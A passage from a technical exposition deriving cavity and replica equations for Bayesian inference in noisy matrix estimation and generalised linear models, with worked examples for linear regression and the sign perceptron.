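$$b=\mathbb E\tanh\big(\lambda b+\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z\big),\qquad q=\mathbb E\tanh^2\big(\lambda b+\sqrt{\lambda q}\,z\big).$$

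At $\lambda=2$ these equations have the trivial solution $b=q=0$, a second solution $b=q\approx0.62$, and a third with $b=0$ and $q\approx0.31$. In the third, the students overlap partly with each other but not at all with the teacher, which Montanari and Sen call the spin glass phase. A student who assumes the wrong noise level can end up there. In matched inference the Nishimori identity requires $b=q$, which rules out the third solution.

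## Removing one weight and one example in a learning problem

In the noisy matrix every pair of unknowns has its own coupling, so deleting one unknown was enough to find the self-consistency equation. The weights of a generalised linear model have no such couplings in general. Each example adds to the log-posterior a term $\ln P_{\rm out}(y_\mu\mid z_\mu)$ that depends on all $N$ weights and need not be quadratic or even continuous. The weights influence one another only through the examples, a structure that Clark and Sompolinsky (2024) call bipartite in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*. The weights are on one side, the examples are on the other, and the entries of the data matrix couple the two.

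The cavity argument now requires removing an example and, separately, a weight. Removing an example gives the distribution of the students' predictions on it, which depends on $q$. Removing a weight gives the field that the examples exert on it. The strength $r$ of this field depends on those predictions. *Statistical mechanics approach to 1-bit compressed sensing* (2013), which treats the recovery of a vector from the signs of its projections, calls the two reduced problems the $i$-cavity and $\mu$-cavity systems.

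### Leaving out one example

Removing one example comes from older work on perceptrons, to which Mézard applied the cavity method in 1989. Luo and Wong (2018), in *The Cavity Approach to Noisy Learning in Nonlinear Perceptrons*, build their theory on the cavity activation. An activation is the weighted sum $z_\mu$ that a perceptron computes from input $\mu$, and the cavity activation is the value it would have if the perceptron had been trained without that example. *Mean-field theory of learning* justifies this definition by noting that a network with no information about an example has a random activation on it.

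Let $\langle\cdot\rangle_{\setminus\mu}$ denote the average over the posterior given the other $M-1$ examples. Let $x^1,x^2,\dots$ be replicas drawn from this posterior, $z^1,z^2,\dots$ their activations on input $\mu$, and $z^*$ the teacher's activation on the same input. Row $\mu$ of $\Phi$ is independent of the replicas and the teacher's weights, so by the same argument as for the cavity field, the activations are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance of $z^a$ and $z^b$ is the overlap $Q_{ab}$.

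If the overlaps concentrate, each activation has variance $\rho$ and any two have covariance $q$, including pairs that contain the teacher. Hence

$$z^a=\omega+\sqrt V\,\xi^a,\qquad z^*=\omega+\sqrt V\,\xi^*,\qquad \omega=\sqrt q\,\zeta,\qquad V=\rho-q,$$

with independent standard Gaussians $\zeta,\xi^*,\xi^1,\xi^2,\dots$. The common part $\omega=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_i\Phi_{\mu i}\langle x_i\rangle_{\setminus\mu}$ is the mean prediction of the students. It has variance $q$ over datasets and inputs, while $V$ is the posterior variance around it. In matched inference the teacher is one more draw from the same Gaussian, so $V$ is also the mean squared error of $\omega$ as an estimate of $z^*$. Luo and Wong's student minimises a training error instead of sampling a matched posterior, and they need a separate number for its covariance with the teacher.

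Now reveal the label. Given $\omega$, it has probability

$$\mathcal Z_{\rm out}(y,\omega,V)=\int\frac{d\xi}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\xi^2/2}\,P_{\rm out}\big(y\mid\omega+\sqrt V\,\xi\big).$$

This is the likelihood smoothed over the uncertainty that remains about the activation. Barbier and colleagues treat it as a second scalar channel, in which one knows $\omega$ and must infer the hidden Gaussian $\xi^*$ from $y$. The output function is the derivative of its logarithm,

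$$g(y,\omega,V)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\omega}\ln\mathcal Z_{\rm out}(y,\omega,V)=\frac{\mathbb E[z\mid y,\omega]-\omega}{V}.$$

Differentiating the Gaussian density under the integral gives the second form, which shows that adding example $\mu$ to the training set moves the students' mean activation on that example from $\omega$ to $\omega+Vg$. The term $Vg$ is the counterpart of the Onsager reaction term in the noisy matrix, and subtracting it from the trained activation gives the cavity activation. Luo and Wong find a relation of the same form for their student, in which the trained activation equals the cavity activation plus a susceptibility times the negative derivative of the example's error.

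### Leaving out one weight

Weight $i$ shifts the activation on example $\mu$ by $\Phi_{\mu i}x_i/\sqrt N$, which is small. Let $\omega_{\mu\setminus i}$ be the mean cavity prediction with the $i$-th term left out of the sum. For a given value of $x_i$, averaging the likelihood of $y_\mu$ over the other weights gives the smoothed likelihood at a shifted argument, and the examples together give

$$P(x_i\mid y,\Phi)\;\propto\;P_X(x_i)\prod_{\mu=1}^M\mathcal Z_{\rm out}\Big(y_\mu,\;\omega_{\mu\setminus i}+\frac{\Phi_{\mu i}x_i}{\sqrt N},\;V\Big).$$

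The product form assumes that the examples act on $x_i$ independently once each has been averaged over the remaining weights. *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (Lauditi, Troiani and Mézard, 2023) obtains this form from belief propagation, which computes marginals exactly on graphs without loops.

Expand the logarithm of each factor to second order in the shift. The third-order terms have size $N^{-3/2}$, and there are only about $N$ of them, so their sum vanishes. What remains is

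$$P(x_i\mid y,\Phi)\propto P_X(x_i)\,e^{\bar h_ix_i-\frac12A_ix_i^2},\qquad \bar h_i=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_\mu\Phi_{\mu i}\,g_\mu,\qquad A_i=-\frac1N\sum_\mu\Phi_{\mu i}^2\,\partial_\omega g_\mu ,$$

with $g_\mu=g(y_\mu,\omega_{\mu\setminus i},V)$. The field $\bar h_i$ is a sum of $M$ small contributions, one per example. The smoothing matters here, since the likelihood of a sign perceptron jumps from 0 to 1 and has no usable derivative, whereas $\mathcal Z_{\rm out}$ is a smooth function of $\omega$ whenever $V>0$.

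Three averages remain, and all of them follow from the fact that probabilities add up to one. (Sums over $y$ become integrals when the labels are continuous.) Differentiating $\sum_y\mathcal Z_{\rm out}(y,\omega,V)=1$ gives

$$\sum_y\mathcal Z_{\rm out}\,g=0 .$$

If the teacher's weight $x_i^*$ were zero, each $g_\mu$ would average to zero, and $\bar h_i$ would be pure noise with variance $\frac1N\sum_\mu\Phi_{\mu i}^2\,g_\mu^2\to\alpha\,\mathbb E[g^2]$.

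The teacher's weight is not zero, and it shifts the law of $y_\mu$ to $\mathcal Z_{\rm out}(y,\omega_{\mu\setminus i}+\Phi_{\mu i}x_i^*/\sqrt N,V)$. To first order this changes the average of $g_\mu$ by

$$\frac{\Phi_{\mu i}x_i^*}{\sqrt N}\sum_y(\partial_\omega\mathcal Z_{\rm out})\,g=\frac{\Phi_{\mu i}x_i^*}{\sqrt N}\,\mathbb E[g^2].$$

Multiplying by $\Phi_{\mu i}/\sqrt N$ and summing over the examples shows that $\bar h_i$ has mean $\alpha\,\mathbb E[g^2]\,x_i^*$. Differentiating $\sum_y\mathcal Z_{\rm out}\,g=0$ once more with respect to $\omega$ gives $\mathbb E[-\partial_\omega g]=\mathbb E[g^2]$, so $A_i$ tends to the same coefficient, $\alpha\,\mathbb E[g^2]$.

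The mean of the field per unit of $x_i^*$, the variance of the field and the coefficient of the quadratic term are thus the same number,

$$r=\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[g(y,\omega,V)^2\big],\qquad \omega=\sqrt q\,\zeta,\quad V=\rho-q,\quad y\sim\mathcal Z_{\rm out}(\cdot,\omega,V),$$

and the marginal is once more the posterior of the effective scalar channel, with a different formula for $r$ than in the noisy matrix. The other equation, $q=\mathbb E[x^*\langle x\rangle_r]$, is unchanged, because it concerns only that channel.

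Lauditi and colleagues also treat students with a wrong prior or noise model. The three averages then differ, so the equations have three conjugate numbers. Barbier and colleagues write the matched equation as $r=\frac{\alpha}{\rho-q}\,\mathbb E[\langle\xi\rangle^2]$, where $\langle\xi\rangle=\sqrt V\,g$ is the posterior mean of the hidden Gaussian in the second channel. They prove that the limiting overlap solves this pair of equations for data matrices with independent entries of mean zero, unit variance and bounded third moment.

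### What the two numbers measure

The average squared derivative of a log-likelihood is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation determines a parameter. Here $\mathbb E[g^2]$ is the Fisher information that one label carries about a shift in $\omega$. Since weight $i$ shifts $\omega$ by $\Phi_{\mu i}x_i/\sqrt N$, one example carries roughly $\mathbb E[g^2]/N$ of information about that weight, and $M$ examples carry $\alpha\,\mathbb E[g^2]=r$. So $r$ is the information the whole training set carries about a single weight, and $q$ measures how well that information determines the weights.

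When $q$ grows, $V$ shrinks, and uncertainty about the other $N-1$ weights accounts for less of the variation in each label. Each label then carries more information about weight $i$, which raises $r$ and in turn $q$. Barbier and colleagues prove that the right side of the equation for $r$ never decreases as $q$ grows.

In the noisy matrix problem $r=\lambda q$, so an unknown receives no information until the others are partly known. In a learning problem the inputs are known, and $r$ is usually positive at $q=0$. The exceptions are outputs that don't depend on the sign of the activation, such as $|z_\mu|$. For these, $\mathcal Z_{\rm out}$ is even in $\omega$, $g$ vanishes at $\omega=0$, and $q=r=0$ is a solution if the prior has mean zero.

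As $q$ approaches $\rho$, the smoothing disappears and $\mathbb E[g^2]$ tends to the Fisher information of the output itself. For additive Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$, this limit is $1/\Delta$, so $r$ cannot exceed $\alpha/\Delta$.

### Linear regression

For $y_\mu=z_\mu+$ Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$, the smoothed likelihood is a Gaussian density with mean $\omega$ and variance $\Delta+V$. Therefore

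$$g=\frac{y-\omega}{\Delta+V},\qquad \mathbb E[g^2]=\frac1{\Delta+V},\qquad r=\frac{\alpha}{\Delta+E},$$

where $E=V=\rho-q$ is the mean squared error per weight. The errors on all the other weights act as extra noise of variance $E$ on every example. Lauditi and colleagues reach the same result in the form of a direct measurement of $x_i^*$ with noise variance $(\Delta+E)/\alpha$.

Communications engineers encountered this equation when separating the signals of many users on one channel. If all the other users' symbols were known, one user's signal-to-noise ratio would be $\alpha/\Delta$. Interference multiplies this ratio by $\Delta/(\Delta+E)$, called the multiuser efficiency. Guo and Verdú checked the Gaussian form of the effective channel in a simulation with only 8 users and 12 measurements. Over 10,000 trials, the histogram of one user's posterior mean was strongly non-Gaussian, but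 applying the inverse of the predicted scalar function to the posterior means gave a histogram close to the predicted Gaussian.

A Gaussian prior of variance 1 makes the equations solvable by hand. The scalar channel gives $q=r/(1+r)$, so $E=1/(1+r)$, and inserting $r$ yields

$$E=\frac{\Delta+E}{\Delta+E+\alpha}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E^2+E(\Delta+\alpha-1)-\Delta=0 .$$

Only one root is positive. At $\alpha=\Delta=1$, where there are as many examples as weights and the noise is as strong as the signal, the equation is $E^2+E-1=0$, so $E=0.618$. If the other weights were known, $r$ would be 1 instead of $0.618$ and the error would be $0.5$. At $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=0.5$ the equation is $E^2+1.5E-0.5=0$, which gives $E=0.281$, compared with $0.2$ if the other weights were known.

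Iterating the two equations leads to the same root. Starting from $E=1$ at $\alpha=\Delta=1$, the successive errors are $0.667$, $0.625$ and $0.619$.

The quadratic for $E$ can be checked in two ways without the cavity argument. First, as $\Delta\to0$ it gives $E=1-\alpha$ for $\alpha<1$ and $E=0$ for $\alpha\ge1$. This agrees with linear algebra, since $M$ exact equations fix $M$ of the $N$ directions and leave the others at their prior variance. Second, a Gaussian prior makes the posterior Gaussian, so $E$ is the average eigenvalue of the posterior covariance matrix, and random matrix theory gives the same quadratic for this average.

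For other priors only the scalar channel changes. With weights $\pm1$, $q=\mathbb E\tanh(r+\sqrt r\,z)$, and at $\alpha=\Delta=1$ the error is $0.589$, slightly below the $0.618$ for Gaussian weights. Reeves and Pfister (2019) describe their proof of the general formula for Gaussian data matrices in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*. With $\Delta=1$, the optimal error is that of a scalar Gaussian channel whose signal-to-noise ratio minimises an explicit function, and the stationary points of that function satisfy $r=\alpha/(1+E)$.

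### The sign perceptron

Let $y=\mathrm{sign}(z)$ and $\rho=1$. Write $\varphi$ for the standard normal density and $H(u)=\int_u^\infty\varphi(t)\,dt$ for its upper tail. The smoothed likelihood is the probability that a Gaussian with mean $\omega$ and variance $V=1-q$ has sign $y$. With $u=\omega/\sqrt V$,

$$\mathcal Z_{\rm out}=H(-yu),\qquad g=\frac{y\,\varphi(u)}{\sqrt V\,H(-yu)} .$$

Average $g^2$ over the two labels with weights $H(-u)$ and $H(u)$. One power of $H$ cancels in each term, and

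$$\frac{\varphi(u)^2}{V}\Big[\frac1{H(-u)}+\frac1{H(u)}\Big]=\frac{\varphi(u)^2}{V\,H(u)H(-u)},$$

since $H(u)+H(-u)=1$. The equation for $r$ is therefore

$$r=\frac{\alpha}{1-q}\;\mathbb E\left[\frac{\varphi(u)^2}{H(u)H(-u)}\right],\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\;z ,$$

with $z$ a standard Gaussian. At $q=0$ the expectation is $2/\pi\approx0.64$. Noiseless linear regression has $r=\alpha$ at the same point, so for a student who knows nothing yet, the sign of the activation carries 64% of the information in its exact value.

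To predict the label of a new input, one can use a single student drawn from the posterior. Its activation and the teacher's are Gaussians with correlation $q$, and two such variables have opposite signs with probability

$$\varepsilon_{\rm student}=\frac1\pi\arccos q .$$

A better prediction is the label that most students would give, which is the sign of $\omega$. The correlation of $\omega$ with the teacher's activation is $q/\sqrt q=\sqrt q$, so the error is $\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt q$, the smallest that any rule can achieve. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) uses this error as the baseline for judging practical classifiers.

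For Gaussian weights $q=r/(1+r)$, so $r=q/(1-q)$. The factor $1/(1-q)$ cancels from both sides and leaves

$$q=\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{\varphi(u)^2}{H(u)H(-u)}\right],$$

which one can solve numerically in a few steps:

| $\alpha$ | $q$ | error of one student | error of the majority of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 33.8% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 0.728 | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 0.932 | 11.8% | 8.4% |

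For large $\alpha$, $u$ spreads widely, and only inputs with $u$ of order one, which lie close to the students' decision boundary, contribute to the expectation. Replacing the density of $u$ by its value at zero gives $1-q\approx1.93/\alpha^2$. The error of the majority then falls as $0.4417/\alpha$, with the constant that Aubin and colleagues report. The error of one student falls as $0.625/\alpha$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

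Some ordinary training methods come close to this limit without sampling the posterior. In Aubin and colleagues' analysis, logistic regression with a well-chosen penalty on the squared weights has an error within about $10^{-5}$ of the optimum. At large $\alpha$, the classifier with the largest margin has error $0.500/\alpha$, while the error of least-squares fitting of the labels falls only as $0.24/\sqrt\alpha$.

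For weights $\pm1$, the first equation becomes $q=\mathbb E\tanh(r+\sqrt r\,z)$. The two equations can then have several solutions at the same $\alpha$, which causes the sudden jump to perfect learning near $\alpha=1.249$.

### Errors from skipping the removals

Linear regression shows what happens if one uses the trained activation in place of the cavity activation. The residual on a training example is

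$$y-(\omega+Vg)=\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+V}\,(y-\omega),$$

which is smaller than the residual on an unseen one. At $\alpha=\Delta=1$ the mean squared residual of the posterior mean is $0.618$ on the training set and $1.618$ on fresh data. Treating training residuals as independent of the inputs would therefore understate the noise in the effective channel.

Clark and Sompolinsky give an example in which the mistake leads to a contradiction. In the capacity problem, with random labels and no teacher, they look for the weight vector that separates $\alpha N$ points with the largest margin. This vector is a sum over the examples, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient $\ell_\mu\ge0$ that is positive only for points exactly on the margin. Assuming that the coefficients are independent of the data gives a mean squared weight of $\alpha\langle\ell^2\rangle$. But the optimality conditions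 imply a different value, $\alpha\langle\ell\rangle$, by algebra alone.

Removing one weight, and letting the examples respond when it returns, puts a factor $S^2$ into the first expression, where

$$S=1-\frac{\text{number of points on the margin}}{N},$$

and the two expressions then agree. The careless calculation still gives the right capacity, $1/\alpha=\mathbb E[\max(0,\kappa-z)^2]$ for margin $\kappa$, which is Gardner's $\alpha=2$ at $\kappa=0$. Clark and Sompolinsky trace this to a symmetry: rescaling the coefficients changes $S$ but not which points the perceptron can separate, so $S$ cancels. Other quantities, such as the distribution of the coefficients, do depend on $S$.

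The removals themselves rest on the assumption that taking away one example or one weight hardly changes the rest of the system. *Penalization-induced shrinking without rotation in high dimensional GLM regression* (2022) argues that dropping one data point out of very many should not influence the result, and replaces the overlaps of the full system by their leave-one-out values on that ground. This is a plausibility argument, and it can fail. Luo and Wong compute the squared length of the change in the whole weight vector when one example joins the training set. If $t$ is the cavity activation of an example and $x(t)$ its trained activation, the change is

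$$\frac{(x_0-t_0)^2}{1-\alpha\big\langle(1-\partial x/\partial t)^2\big\rangle},$$

with the average taken over the examples and the subscript 0 marking the new one. A finite value is negligible when spread over $N$ weights. As the denominator approaches zero, however, a single example can move the system to a distant solution. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, $1-\partial x/\partial t=V/(\Delta+V)$, and the subtracted term equals $q^2/\alpha$. At $\alpha=\Delta=1$ this is about $0.15$, and the removal is safe.

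Removing an example also lowers $\alpha$ by $1/N$, and removing a weight raises it by about $\alpha/N$. As in the noisy matrix case, these changes are negligible where $q$ is continuous, and Barbier and colleagues prove continuity for all but a countable set of $\alpha$.

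## The replica calculation and where the conjugate parameter comes from

The cavity argument gives equations for $q$ and $r$ but no value for the free entropy. The replica method computes the free entropy directly, and the conditions for a stationary point are the same two equations. In this calculation, $r$ first appears as a multiplier that holds an overlap at a chosen value, and later turns out to be the strength of a field.

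### Averaging powers of the normalising constant

Keep the quadratic term of the Gaussian likelihood in the exponent, so that for the noisy matrix

$$Z(Y)=\int\prod_i dP_X(x_i)\,\exp\sum_{i<j}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda}{N}}\,Y_{ij}x_ix_j-\frac{\lambda}{2N}x_i^2x_j^2\Big].$$

The logarithm in $\mathbb E\ln Z$ stands between the average and the exponential, and this makes the average hard. Since $Z^n=1+n\ln Z+O(n^2)$, one can write instead

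$$\mathbb E\ln Z=\lim_{n\to0}\frac1n\ln\mathbb E\,Z^n .$$

For a positive integer $n$, $Z^n$ is a product of $n$ identical integrals, one for each student, and all the students share the same data. The average over Gaussian noise is then easy to compute.

The teacher joins the students as follows. With the normalisation above, $Z(Y)=P(Y)/P_0(Y)$, where $P_0$ is the density the data would have if they were pure noise. Averaging $Z^n$ over real data is therefore the same as averaging $Z^{n+1}$ over pure noise. The extra factor of $Z$ is an integral over the teacher, which we label as replica 0. For a single entry, write $u_a=x_i^ax_j^a$. The average over a standard Gaussian $Y_{ij}$ is

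$$\mathbb E\exp\Big\{\sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda}{N}}\,Y_{ij}\sum_{a=0}^nu_a-\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{a=0}^nu_a^2\Big\}=\exp\Big\{\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{0\le a<b\le n}u_au_b\Big\}.$$

The average produces a square, whose $a=b$ terms cancel the quadratic term of the likelihood. Multiplying over all $i<j$ gives, up to a factor that stays bounded as $N$ grows,

$$\mathbb E\,Z^n=\int\prod_{a=0}^n\prod_idP_X(x_i^a)\;\exp\Big\{\frac{\lambda N}{2}\sum_{0\le a<b\le n}Q_{ab}^2\Big\}.$$

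The noise has disappeared. The replicas were independent given the data, and now they attract one another, but only through their overlaps.

The noise here need not be Gaussian. Each entry carries a signal of size $1/\sqrt N$, so only the second-order effect of that signal survives in the sum. *Constrained Low-rank Matrix Estimation* (2017) shows that in the matched case any noise applied separately to each entry enters the theory through one number, its Fisher information about the signal. Keeping only the sign of each $Y_{ij}$, for example, preserves $2/\pi$ of the information, as with the sign perceptron at $q=0$. The results for $\lambda$ then hold with $2\lambda/\pi$ in its place, and for $\pm1$ entries the threshold moves from $\lambda=1$ to $\lambda=\pi/2\approx1.57$.

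### One student and the teacher

With $n=1$ there is a single overlap $Q_{01}$, and for $\pm1$ entries the integral is the normalising constant of the Curie–Weiss model, a magnet in which all pairs of spins attract one another equally. Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, solves that model by counting. The number of $\pm1$ vectors with overlap $q$ with a given vector is a binomial coefficient, which grows like $e^{N\mathcal H(q)}$, where

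$$\mathcal H(q)=-\frac{1+q}2\ln\frac{1+q}2-\frac{1-q}2\ln\frac{1-q}2 .$$

The largest term dominates the sum over $q$, so $\frac1N\ln\mathbb E\,Z\to\max_q\big[\tfrac{\lambda}{2}q^2+\mathcal H(q)-\ln2\big]$.

A general prior has no binomial coefficient, but a delta function can do the counting. Write it as a Fourier integral, with the multiplier $r$ running along the imaginary axis:

$$\delta\Big(Nq-\sum_ix_i^0x_i^1\Big)=\int_{-i\infty}^{i\infty}\frac{dr}{2\pi i}\;e^{-rNq}\prod_ie^{\,r\,x_i^0x_i^1}.$$

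The constraint couples all $N$ unknowns, but its Fourier form splits into one factor for each. For $\pm1$ entries each factor averages to $\cosh r$, so the integrand is $\exp\{N(\ln\cosh r-rq)\}$. For large $N$ one moves the contour to pass through the real stationary point, where $\tanh r=q$.

An overlap of $q=0.6$ means agreement at 80% of the positions. The stationary point is then $r=\ln2\approx0.693$, and $\ln\cosh r-rq=-0.193$. The binomial formula gives the same value, $\mathcal H(0.6)-\ln2=-0.193$. Two $\pm1$ variables with joint weight $e^{rx^0x^1}$ agree with probability $e^r/(e^r+e^{-r})$, which is 80% at $r=\ln2$. So the multiplier $r$ is the coupling at which two copies of one unknown agree with the probability that corresponds to the overlap $q$.

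Maximising over $q$ as well gives $r=\lambda q$. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, the simplest case, $\lambda q$ is the field that all the other spins exert on one spin, so the multiplier $r$ equals this field.

The case $n=1$ also gives a result without a limit in $n$. For $\pm1$ entries and $\lambda<1$ the maximum is at $q=0$, and a Gaussian approximation to the overlap shows that $\mathbb E\,Z$ tends to the constant $e^{-\lambda/2}/\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. The average of $\ln Z$ cannot be negative, because it is the relative entropy between the data and pure noise, and it cannot exceed $\ln\mathbb E\,Z$, so the free entropy per unknown tends to zero for every $\lambda<1$. Above the threshold, $\ln\mathbb E\,Z$ and $\mathbb E\ln Z$ differ greatly. At $\lambda=2$, $\frac1N\ln\mathbb E\,Z$ tends to $0.327$, while the free entropy is about $0.041$. Rare datasets with an enormous $Z$ dominate $\mathbb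 E\,Z$, and taking $n$ to zero removes their influence.

### Fixing all the overlaps

For general $n$, insert one delta function, with its own multiplier $r_{ab}$, for each of the $n(n+1)/2$ pairs. The integrand splits over the unknowns again, and

$$\mathbb E\,Z^n\simeq\int\prod_{a<b}dq_{ab}\,dr_{ab}\;e^{N S(q,r)},$$

$$S(q,r)=\sum_{0\le a<b\le n}\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2}q_{ab}^2-r_{ab}q_{ab}\Big)+\ln\int\prod_{a=0}^ndP_X(x^a)\,\exp\Big\{\sum_{a<b}r_{ab}x^ax^b\Big\}.$$

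The last integral contains $n+1$ copies of a single unknown. Since $N$ appears only as a prefactor, a stationary point of $S$ dominates for large $N$. At this point, $r_{ab}=\lambda q_{ab}$ and $q_{ab}=\langle x^ax^b\rangle$, where the average uses the weight inside the last integral.

Two steps here are not rigorous. The formula for $\mathbb E\ln Z$ requires taking $n\to0$ before $N\to\infty$, but the method swaps these limits so that it can apply the stationary-point argument at fixed $n$. It also extends a formula derived only for integer $n$ to real $n$. This extension is not unique, because adding a multiple of $\sin(\pi n)$ changes the slope at $n=0$ without changing the values at integers. For the noisy matrix, Barbier proves the resulting formula by an interpolation argument that uses neither step.

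### One overlap for every pair

Now assume that $q_{ab}=q$ and $r_{ab}=r$ for all $0\le a<b\le n$. This replica-symmetric assumption has two parts.

By the Nishimori identity, the pairs that contain the teacher get the same value as the pairs that do not. *Central limit theorem for the overlaps on the Nishimori line* (2023) also treats the teacher as the 0-th replica, and notes that the joint distribution of the overlaps is invariant under permutations of the replicas even at finite $N$.

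The other part is that each overlap settles on a single value, and permutation symmetry alone does not guarantee this, as the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model shows at low temperature. Zdeborová and Krzakala give the physicists' argument for the matched case. The overlap with the teacher is a magnetisation, that is, a derivative of the free energy with respect to a field, and such derivatives settle on their averages in large systems. By the Nishimori identity the overlap between students has the same distribution, so it settles too. The central limit theorem for the noisy matrix with bounded entries describes what remains: multiplied by $\sqrt N$, the deviations of the overlaps from their limit are jointly Gaussian. (Structured priors on sparse graphs can violate replica symmetry even in matched inference, as *Bayesian Inference with Structured Signal* (2026) finds, though not in the noisy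 matrix.)

With equal overlaps, the first part of $S$ becomes $\frac{n(n+1)}2\big(\frac\lambda2q^2-rq\big)$. The integral over the copies still couples them, through

$$\sum_{a<b}x^ax^b=\frac12\Big(\sum_ax^a\Big)^2-\frac12\sum_a(x^a)^2 .$$

The identity $e^{s^2/2}=\mathbb E_g\,e^{gs}$, for a standard Gaussian $g$, turns the square into a linear term. (Physicists call this step a Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation.) Once $g$ is given the copies are independent, and

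$$\int\prod_{a=0}^ndP_X(x^a)\,e^{\,r\sum_{a<b}x^ax^b}=\mathbb E_g\big[\mathcal Z_r(g)^{\,n+1}\big],\qquad \mathcal Z_r(g)=\int dP_X(x)\,e^{\sqrt r\,gx-\frac r2x^2}.$$

Set one factor aside for the teacher and call its variable $x^*$. The standard Gaussian density of $g$ times $e^{\sqrt r\,gx^*-rx^{*2}/2}$ is the density of a Gaussian with mean $\sqrt r\,x^*$. So $g=\sqrt r\,x^*+z$ with a new standard Gaussian $z$, and the integral equals $\mathbb E_{x^*,z}[\mathcal Z_r(\sqrt r\,x^*+z)^n]$. As $n\to0$ its logarithm tends to $n\,\psi(r)$, where

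$$\psi(r)=\mathbb E\ln\int dP_X(x)\,\exp\Big\{\big(r\,x^*+\sqrt r\,z\big)x-\frac r2x^2\Big\}$$

is the free entropy of the effective scalar channel. Dividing $S$ by $n$ and letting $n\to0$ gives the replica-symmetric potential

$$\varphi(q,r)=\frac{\lambda q^2}{4}-\frac{rq}{2}+\psi(r).$$

The factor $\frac12$ in front of $rq$ comes from the number of pairs of replicas, since $\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$ divided by $n$ tends to $\frac12$ as $n\to0$. Without a teacher there are $\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$ pairs and the same ratio tends to $-\frac12$, which reverses the signs of the $q^2$ and $rq$ terms in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick potential.

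### The cavity field inside the replica calculation

The Gaussian variable $g$ is the output $y=\sqrt r\,x^*+z$ of the effective scalar channel. Multiplying it by $\sqrt r$ gives $r\,x^*+\sqrt r\,z$, the posterior mean $\bar h_i$ of the cavity field.

The agreement goes back to a step before the replica-symmetric assumption. Hold all the unknowns except $x_i$ fixed in every replica, and average over the noise in row $i$ of the matrix. The cavity section showed that the fields $h_i^a$ are then jointly Gaussian, with mean $\lambda x_i^*Q_{*a}$ and covariance $\lambda Q_{ab}$. Combining this with the quadratic term of the likelihood gives

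$$\mathbb E\exp\Big\{\sum_{a=1}^n\Big(x_i^ah_i^a-\frac{\lambda}{2}Q_{aa}(x_i^a)^2\Big)\Big\}=\exp\Big\{\lambda\sum_{0\le a<b\le n}Q_{ab}\,x_i^ax_i^b\Big\},$$

which is the single-unknown weight in $S$ with $r_{ab}=\lambda q_{ab}$. For two students, the multiplier $r_{ab}$ is therefore the covariance of the cavity fields that act on them. For the teacher and a student, it is the strength with which the student's field points towards $x_i^*$. The rest of the two derivations can be matched line by line.

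| Cavity argument | Replica calculation |
|---|---|
| The total variance $\lambda\rho$ of each field cancels the quadratic term of the likelihood | The $a=b$ terms of the noise average cancel the same quadratic term |
| Overlaps concentrate on $q$ | All $q_{ab}$ are equal at the stationary point |
| Noise $\sqrt r\,z$ that the data fix and all replicas share | Gaussian $g$ that decouples the copies |
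| Mean $r\,x_i^*$ of the field | Shift of $g$ after absorbing the teacher's factor |
| $r=\lambda q$ from the covariance of the fields | Stationarity in $q$ |
| $q=\mathbb E[x^*\langle x\rangle_r]$ from averaging the marginal | Stationarity in $r$ |

The agreement is harder to see in the Hopfield model, a model of associative memory whose couplings come from stored patterns. Earlier work had disputed that the cavity equations reproduce the replica results there, but *Mean-field message-passing equations in the Hopfield model and its generalizations* (Mézard, 2016) shows explicitly that they do.

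### The two equations as stationarity conditions

Setting $\partial\varphi/\partial q=\frac{\lambda q}2-\frac r2$ to zero gives $r=\lambda q$. The derivative in $r$ takes a few more steps. Differentiating the exponent in $\psi$ produces

$$\psi'(r)=\mathbb E\Big[x^*\langle x\rangle_r+\frac{z\,\langle x\rangle_r}{2\sqrt r}-\frac12\langle x^2\rangle_r\Big].$$

Gaussian integration by parts replaces $\mathbb E[z\langle x\rangle_r]$ by $\sqrt r\,\mathbb E[\langle x^2\rangle_r-\langle x\rangle_r^2]$. The terms in $\langle x^2\rangle_r$ cancel and leave $\mathbb E[x^*\langle x\rangle_r]-\frac12\mathbb E[\langle x\rangle_r^2]$. By the Nishimori identity for the scalar channel the two averages are equal, so

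$$\psi'(r)=\frac12\,\mathbb E\big[x^*\langle x\rangle_r\big],$$

and $\partial\varphi/\partial r=0$ becomes $q=\mathbb E[x^*\langle x\rangle_r]$.

A Gaussian prior of variance 1 allows a check by hand. Here $\psi(r)=\frac r2-\frac12\ln(1+r)$. For $\lambda>1$ the non-zero solution found earlier, $q=1-1/\lambda$ with $r=\lambda-1$, gives

$$\varphi=\frac{\lambda-1}{2}-\frac{(\lambda-1)^2}{4\lambda}-\frac12\ln\lambda .$$

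Its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $(\lambda-1)^2/4\lambda^2=q^2/4$, the slope that the exact relation between the free entropy and the squared overlap requires.

For $\pm1$ entries, $\psi(r)=\mathbb E\ln\cosh(r+\sqrt r\,z)-\frac r2$. At $\lambda=2$, $q\approx0.618$ and $r\approx1.236$ give $\psi\approx0.232$ and $\varphi\approx0.041$. The mutual information between teacher and data is $\frac{\lambda}{4}-\varphi\approx0.459$ nats per unknown, about two thirds of the $\ln2\approx0.693$ needed to identify every label.

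### Generalised linear models

In a learning problem the data matrix $\Phi$ takes the place of the matrix noise. Averaging over one row of $\Phi$ makes the activations $z^0,\dots,z^n$ of the teacher and the students jointly Gaussian with covariance $Q_{ab}$, and all of them must account for the same label. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\,Z^n=\int\prod_{a=0}^n\prod_idP_X(x_i^a)\;\Big[\int dy\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,Q)}\prod_{a=0}^nP_{\rm out}(y\mid z^a)\Big]^M .$$

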